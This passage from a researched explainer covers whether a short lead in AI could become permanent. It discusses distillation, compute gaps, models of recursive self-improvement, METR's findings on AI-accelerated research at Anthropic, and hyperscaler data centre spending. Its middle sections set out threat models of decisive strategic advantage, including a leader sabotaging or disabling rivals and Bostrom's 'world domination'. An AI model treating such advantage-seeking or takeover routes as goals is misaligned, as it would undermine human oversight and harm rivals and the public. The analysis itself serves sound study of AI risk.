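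Distillation requires a modest amount of text. According to Epoch AI, about four billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of doing so, according to The Decoder. It is unknown how much these companies gained from distillation, which tends to work best on narrow benchmarks and does not replace reinforcement learning.

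Falling costs help followers even if they copy nothing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training a program to identify the contents of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Better chips and better algorithms together account for such falls.

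### What a tenfold shortage of compute does

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asked whether developers with so much less compute could make up the difference with more efficient methods. Its answer depends on whether those methods help the followers more than the leader, because if both become twice as efficient, the ratio between them stays the same.

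Inventing better methods probably doesn't meet that condition. A shortage of chips encourages developers to save compute, and DeepSeek has produced important techniques for doing so. But finding new methods takes many experiments, which account for most of a developer's compute spending, and some of the best methods help more at larger scale. The richer companies can also outbid the others for staff. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

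Copying other people's methods saves a follower some research, but less than one might expect. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Copying also takes time. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving during that time. In practice, the follower first has to work out which of many possible methods the leader used.

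Distillation comes closest to meeting Epoch AI's condition, since only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. The evidence is patchy, but Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, rather than tenfold. A leader can also limit it by not releasing its best models publicly. Epoch AI therefore concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that would let them.

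Followers can get close to the leader with far less compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 9% of the compute that went into GPT-5, if Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, and its ECI score was only two points lower. But it came out almost six months after GPT-5. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenth of it is what the leader was using about 17 months ago. Followers are much less than 17 months behind because they use newer techniques than the leader had then. These techniques make up for much of their shortage of compute, but the rest of the shortage is one reason they remain behind.

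### Why cheaper AI doesn't remove the lead

Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can spread quickly while the same companies stay ahead. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which any developer that keeps its budget the same, including the leader, can train a better model than before.

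Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on training and the follower $100 million, and training then becomes ten times as efficient. The follower can now train the model that only the leader could afford at the start, but the leader's $1 billion now buys a model that would originally have cost $10 billion. If efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate and the ratio between the budgets doesn't change, we should expect the follower to stay the same number of months behind.

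The argument is a conceptual model rather than an empirical test. In its simple form, it assumes that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains and uses only models they trained themselves. Distillation breaks the second assumption. The argument also allows for followers catching up completely when a task has a performance ceiling, because extra compute stops being useful at that point. Programs for reading handwritten digits reached 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no budget could buy much of a lead after that. But in direct competition, such as high-speed trading, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a lot.

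### When the lead changed hands

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest any model has led since is a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI found. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. Some of these changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro.

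Google shows how quickly a follower can catch up. On 17 November 2025 its flagship was still Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June. That model scored half a point below OpenAI's o3, released in April, so Google was seven months behind if half a point counts, or a little over three if it doesn't. The next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took the lead. It lost the lead to OpenAI in December, regained it in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and lost it again two weeks later. The margins were about a point each time, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges span roughly ten points, so these models were effectively tied. The news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic took first place in June by one point, its first lead since 2024.

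Meta recovered from much further behind. On 7 April 2026 its best model was a year old, and the frontier had passed that model's score more than 17 months earlier. A day later Meta released Muse Spark, which was about two months behind the frontier. Meta had plenty of compute and had gone on a hiring spree, so its recovery fits Epoch AI's view that compute matters most, but it is weaker evidence that a company without those resources could do the same.

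### What a steady lag implies

If a follower stays six months behind, it eventually gets every capability the leader has, and the leader has each one to itself for six months. Such a lead is decisive only if the leader can do something in those months that the follower can't undo later. For example, a company might sign up customers who then stay. In computer security, AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get open ones of similar ability. Some defenders have begun to do this. Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. By Epoch AI's count, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

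A follower that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in capability, because time horizons now double faster than they used to. To keep the capability gap from growing, the follower would have to shorten its lag as progress sped up.

Followers also can't count on the lag staying the same. They have to keep expanding their compute at about the leader's pace, and China's developers face export controls on chips. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between the US and China may be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that it could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI expects the American lead to persist for two or three years but is unsure about the longer run. It also thinks the capability gap could grow even with a constant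 ratio of compute, if the leaders can run more of the best AI systems on their own research.

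## Could a short lead become permanent?

A lead of a few months is most likely to last if AI systems recursively improve themselves, because each month of the lead would bring more progress than the one before. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

### The same path, six months apart

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, one six months behind the other. Capability here means the amount of research a developer's AI systems can do in a day.

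| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | The leader has |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 times as much as the follower |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 times as much |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 times as much |

Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader, and both double their research output every month. If the leader's systems do 64 units of research a day on 1 July and the follower's do one, the follower will reach 64 units on 1 January, but by then the leader will be at 4,096.

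The 64-fold gap lasts only as long as the fast growth does. If progress slows again, a six-month lead amounts to fewer doublings, and the follower draws closer without doing anything differently. If AI research eventually reaches a limit, the follower gets there six months after the leader.

### What would stop the follower from arriving

A short lead could become permanent only if the leader used it to stop the follower from catching up. The leader could keep its best models private so that nobody can distil them, or persuade a government to restrict chip sales. It could use the income from its better models to outbid the follower for chips, electricity and researchers. Or it could disable the follower through sabotage or force, which is easier to imagine from a state than from a company.

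If the leader outbuys the follower, its lead can grow because the two developers no longer improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, with twice the follower's capability. Its doubling time then falls to three months while the follower's stays at six. After a year, the leader has eight times the follower's capability and the lag has grown to nine months. After two years, it has 32 times the follower's capability and the lag is 15 months.

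Even this follower eventually reaches every level the leader has passed, though with a growing delay. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to stop the follower's progress entirely or reach a position where that progress no longer matters.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as advantages, technological and otherwise, that would allow "complete world domination". The race argument needs a slightly weaker condition, a lead large enough to let its holder prevent all rivals from catching up or resisting.

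Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen. A six-month lead would then be decisive in a six-week takeoff but make little difference in a 20-year one.

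Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that someone could gain a decisive advantage even if AI takeoff is gradual. Many researchers who expected a gradual takeoff had concluded that nobody would. They expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Some project would always be only slightly behind the leader, and others would form coalitions against the leader.

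Kokotajlo measures a lead by how much progress it contains. If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would equal about 30 years of progress at the old speed. At 100 times the old speed, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough, and at 60 times, six months would. Leads of about 30 years at the old speed have been enough for one nation to overpower others. The leader would keep its lead partly by hoarding its discoveries instead of selling or publishing them.

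By Kokotajlo's own account, the argument fails if AI also makes those discoveries leak ten times as often. This is a serious weakness, because better AI should help with copying as well as inventing. The worked example assumes a fixed lag, but if a follower is six months behind mainly because copying takes six months, and AI makes copying ten times as fast, the lag shrinks to about 18 days. Even with a doubling time of one month, the leader would then have only 1.5 times as much as the follower, not 64 times.

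The informal notes in *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstruct an objection by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's and can fight back fairly effectively. This is convincing if the leader has twice as much capability as they do, but less so if it has 64 times as much. A technological lead can also depend on the surrounding economy. Germany's army of 1939, moved back to 1910, would have lacked much of the trade and many of the supply lines it relied on. An AI developer is in a similar position as long as other companies make its chips and supply its power.

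Kokotajlo later found a fault in the case too, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offering an improved version. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution still shows that a gradual takeoff does not rule out a decisive lead, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

### When AI does the research

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has modelled how far doubling times could shrink. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research. They hold the number of chips constant and ask whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

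A simplified version of the model has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, and the next doubling takes more papers:

- If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress is slowing down, and Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle.
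- If it takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress speeds up and, in the model, becomes infinite after eight months.

Each doubling of efficiency provides twice as many researchers, but research also gets harder. Progress therefore speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

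The full model expresses this condition as r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. One more doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers do the work, and therefore:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

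When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doublings get shorter, and when it is below 1, they get longer. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a first doubling of one month. Applying their figures to two developers six months apart shows how much the lead depends on r:

| r | Successive doublings take | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
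| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55 and 74 days | About 14 times the follower's software when the follower starts, about twice 15 months later |
| 1 | 30 days each | 64 times, for as long as the growth lasts |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12 and 8 days | No limit in the model, since the leader's doublings all fit into three months |

If r is 3, the leader would have reached physical limits before the follower had begun. This is the strongest case for the race argument, and a six-month lead could give the leader time to do something irreversible. If r is 0.7, the leader's software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, but the follower then gradually catches up.

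To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They found that software probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. This estimate is uncertain because software progress is hard to measure. Compute was also growing during the years they studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more experiments. The value of r would also eventually fall as software approached its physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are.

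### Chips as the brake

Eth and Davidson discuss two main obstacles to a software explosion. The first is access to chips, because even a million AI researchers would be of little use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. The second is time, because training a new model can take months, however many researchers there are. They argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so both could become faster as software improves. They think this might be enough to keep progress accelerating, but they don't claim that it must be.

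The strength of the brake depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. One equation, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same chips, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress, and 100 times the labour gives about 13 times. Progress is limited much more if nothing can replace the scarce input. In Thomas Kwa's example, half of the work is something other than coding and cannot go any faster, so even infinitely fast coding can only double the output.

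A shortage of chips would slow the leader's acceleration, but it wouldn't necessarily help the follower, because AI researchers also run on chips. Once AI does all the research, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. By Greenblatt's equation, it advances about a tenth as fast as the rival, even if their models are equally good. Copying the leader's algorithms, which a follower can do in months, would not give it the leader's data centres. If a short lead does become permanent, a lasting advantage in compute is a more likely cause than a few months' head start.

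### How much work AI does at the companies

By August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). Before June, the agents had been doing less work than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had far more compute.

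Success rates are a better measure of research progress than hours of work, because an agent can spend all night on a dead end. In November, OpenAI estimated that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents had completed 46% without any help in October, up from 23% in March. The figure was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

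People still made the decisions that shape the rest of the work. High-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' output, and in the six months before the September post, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, so it warns that overall progress will probably be slower than these figures suggest.

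Anthropic's measure is closer to tracking how much of the research AI runs. In September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the work by mid-2027 and research is almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work may have been the easiest to hand over, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

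Google DeepMind looked for an effect on the pace and reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

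The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady, which would make it a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence of acceleration than an index.

### The doubling at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had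 risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's own scores understate its earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

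METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in researchers' labour. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

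The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the speed-up needed by now is around tenfold. Cotra describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

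Compute is the alternative explanation for the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but compute for experiments is a separate input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a company has good reason to buy its researchers more chips when they become more productive. By Greenblatt's equation, tripling software progress takes about seven times the labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times the labour if compute also triples. Allowing for these extra chip purchases, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

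Outsiders can't settle whether a short lead could become permanent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that Anthropic also did not let METR assess how the company divided its research compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

In its filing before going public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early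 warning threshold.

Kokotajlo's baseline forecast is now an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, agrees that this is a real possibility but thinks people changed their forecasts too much in response to METR's findings. He advises readers to be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The paper reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, meaning how badly each one predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

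In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This ratio applies to one scale and doesn't mean that AI research went seven times as fast.

OpenAI may have been catching up on its own delayed progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. That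 would produce a steep fall in loss even if AI had contributed nothing. gw offers this as the explanation that others must improve on, without claiming it is proven.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend.

The bend is also missing from broader capability scores. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use a long answer, so one that predicts text better may not yet gain as much from working through a problem at length. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the more general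 point that loss leaves out everything models learn through reinforcement learning.

### Acceleration can change who leads

All of these measurements compare a developer with its own past. Evidence that a lead is becoming permanent would have to compare developers with one another and show that the same company stays ahead, its lead keeps growing, and rivals fail to reproduce whatever made it faster.

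So far, acceleration has helped followers overtake leaders. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier speed-up to April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and finds that growth in the best ECI score rose by 90%. A comment on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, breaks the trend down by company. It attributes the 2024 speed-up mostly to OpenAI, which overtook its rivals as a result. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

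If AI-assisted research had caused a second doubling in the pace of progress, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic sped up by making the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier. The data for individual companies are sparse, and METR's redacted evidence may count against this explanation. But if it is right, the last big acceleration gave OpenAI an advantage that Anthropic matched in little more than a year.

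The next one could be harder to match if the leader keeps its methods secret, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But OpenAI published its loss curve, although Pachocki acknowledged that this lets competitors see more clearly where the company stands. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later.

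## How does fear of falling behind drive data centre spending?

Companies commit money to data centres years before anyone can know whether a short lead in AI will last, so the belief that it might last is enough to drive spending, even if that belief proves wrong. The largest sums come from the hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and rent out data centres. They record this spending as capital expenditure, the category for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply.

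*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks four of these companies. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
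| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | over $210 billion |

Microsoft's spending plan had been $5 billion higher in July. The company lowered it because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut does not suggest that Microsoft had become more cautious.

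Epoch AI projected $770 billion for 2026, and spending on its measure is probably at or above that. The projection looks slightly too high against Fitzgerald's figures because Fitzgerald counts less than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI put first-quarter spending at $156.1 billion, while Fitzgerald's figures imply about $133 billion.

The companies haven't given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year unless the industry agrees to slow down. Epoch AI's trend also passes a trillion.

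### What the money buys

Most of the spending goes on equipment that wears out or goes out of date within a few years. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, about three-quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Rising memory prices also increased spending.

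A company spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, and the yearly portion is called depreciation. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the same quarter that it spent $51.4 billion. Most of the cost of this year's construction will therefore reduce profits in later years, whether or not customers have arrived by then.

The short lives of AI chips would normally be a reason to wait before buying them. The chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much computing power after three years and 4.8 times as much after six, the period over which Alphabet writes off its servers. So far, though, the shortage of chips has outweighed the benefit of waiting. Epoch AI wrote in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30%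 in 2026, so a company that waited would have paid more for computing power.

### Borrowed money and long leases

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62.4 billion over the year to September, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 financial year.

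Even a very profitable company can spend more cash than its operations bring in. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion, but its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own stock. Data centres were only part of the cause, because a $21.2 billion swing in items such as inventory and unpaid bills was bigger than the $9.1 billion shortfall. Meta plans to raise cash by creating a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

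Some of the largest projects barely appear in the companies' accounts. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal investigation, explains how Meta is financing Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta is a minority owner and the future tenant. Its rent will help repay the bondholders from 2029, under a four-year lease that Meta can extend to 20 years. If Meta leaves early, it has to compensate the bondholders for any losses. Meta thinks this is unlikely and has not recorded a liability for it.

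Agreements like this add up to far more than a year's capital expenditure. At the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to pay more than $3 trillion in future years, according to Bloomberg figures in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion was for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Meta had promised more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that had not begun, some of which run for 30 years.

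The total somewhat overstates AI spending because it includes items such as Meta's consumer gadgets and Amazon's and Alphabet's rights to films and other content. It leaves out existing debts and leases already under way.

### Ordering before the revenue is known

Fear of falling behind produces early contracts because nobody can buy a finished data centre at short notice. Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer has to wait as its stock of compute grows:

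| Value of the developer's compute | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | Half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
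| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The wait grows by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in compute, though there are exceptions. Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Hyperion, by contrast, will probably take four or five years.

A developer that wants a very large new data centre for a model in late 2028 therefore has to order it by the end of 2026, without knowing how much compute it will need. If its needs double every year, it will want four times as much as today, and if they triple, nine times. If it builds for nine times and needs only four, more than half of the capacity will stand idle. If it builds for four and needs nine, it will be able to do less than half of its work, and a new order will take another two years to fill.

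Epoch AI expected investors to respond to this uncertainty by increasing compute about tenfold at a time and seeing what it earned before deciding on the next increase. Longer waits between increases would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Companies seem to have been less patient than that in the contracts they signed in 2026. But Alphabet had already seen some returns when it multiplied its commitments, because its cloud revenue had more than doubled in the year to the third quarter.

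Anthropic's income is less certain. The company had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in future years, and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public.) Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, but most customers pay for what they use and many can leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

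Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash, which would cover a little over a quarter of its cloud commitments. The company told prospective investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A developer in this position ordered chips to avoid falling behind, and now has a new reason to race because it needs a leading model to earn enough to pay for them.

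### What a year's delay costs

Opening sooner is also worth money to a data centre owner who has no interest in the race. The Carnegie Endowment model that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published in June 2026 estimates the lifetime value of an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States from its construction and equipment costs, running costs, revenue, taxes and opening date. In the model, opening a year late reduces that value by more than $500 million, or over 5%, which is about $1.4 million for each day of delay.

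Everything else they varied mattered less:

- Doubling the price of electricity costs less than a year's delay. This is why they advise paying at least double for power to open a year sooner.
- Losing the usual state tax incentives costs about 60% as much as the delay.
- Moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much.

The price of electricity matters little because the equipment is so expensive. Drawing 100 megawatts continuously uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $53 million at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour. The model implies a total value of about $10 billion. Chips that sit in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection earn nothing and keep ageing, so a company whose chips are ready will pay a lot for power that is available now.

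In the model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest largely because they build quickly. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. Germany, where projects take longest, ranks last.

The Carnegie model supports hurrying but does little to show that a delay is ruinous. If the loss is roughly proportional to time, opening six months late costs 2% to 3% of a data centre's value, which an owner could recover from elsewhere in the budget. The race argument needs a much larger loss to the developer using the data centre, whose rivals may take its customers or its place at the frontier while it waits. The model doesn't include that loss, so any premium for winning would come on top of its double price for electricity.

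### What executives have said

Executives have publicly argued for that premium several times. On Alphabet's results call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Part of his reasoning was that Alphabet could put surplus data centres to other uses, which makes overbuilding a fairly cheap mistake.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. If a company built on the assumption that superintelligence was five years away and it arrived in three, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important technology of the age.

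Both compared the costs of two mistakes, and a standard result in the theory of inventories shows how that comparison sets the size of an order. Let u be the cost of having one unit of capacity too few and o the cost of having one too many. The cheapest policy is to build until:

chance that capacity covers demand = u / (u + o)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the company should build enough for an even chance of meeting demand. If being short costs nine times as much, it should build enough to meet demand in 90% of the cases it can foresee. As the cost of being short (u) grows, that share approaches 100%, and the company builds for the highest demand it can foresee. Proponents of the race argument think u is enormous, but neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg gave a figure for it.

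In November 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told staff that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months, for a thousandfold increase in four to five years. He wanted the extra capacity at essentially the same cost, mostly from better chips and software, so the target was not a spending plan, although people have quoted it as one. Because it was a target for serving users, it is clearer evidence that Google expected enormous demand than that it feared a rival's models.

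By October 2026 executives were talking less about the danger of losing and more about orders they could not fill. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Amazon's management called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the world did not work that way. The lone owner of AI in Sequoia Capital's thought experiment would have chosen a schedule closer to that slower one. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence on Amazon's or Alphabet's call.

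Anthropic's prospectus is more explicit about rivalry. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Some of this is routine, because a prospectus has to list possible risks, but few companies would list this risk unless they believed in it.

### How much of the spending is the race?

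Customer demand accounts for a large part of data centre spending. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the year to the third quarter. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier, although new orders in the quarter were 12% lower, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Epoch AI's researchers estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens (fragments of text) was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grew three- to fourfold. A company whose demand was outgrowing its capacity this fast would build quickly even without the race argument.

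Frontier developers are also only some of the users. Epoch AI divided up the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, which it put at the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips:

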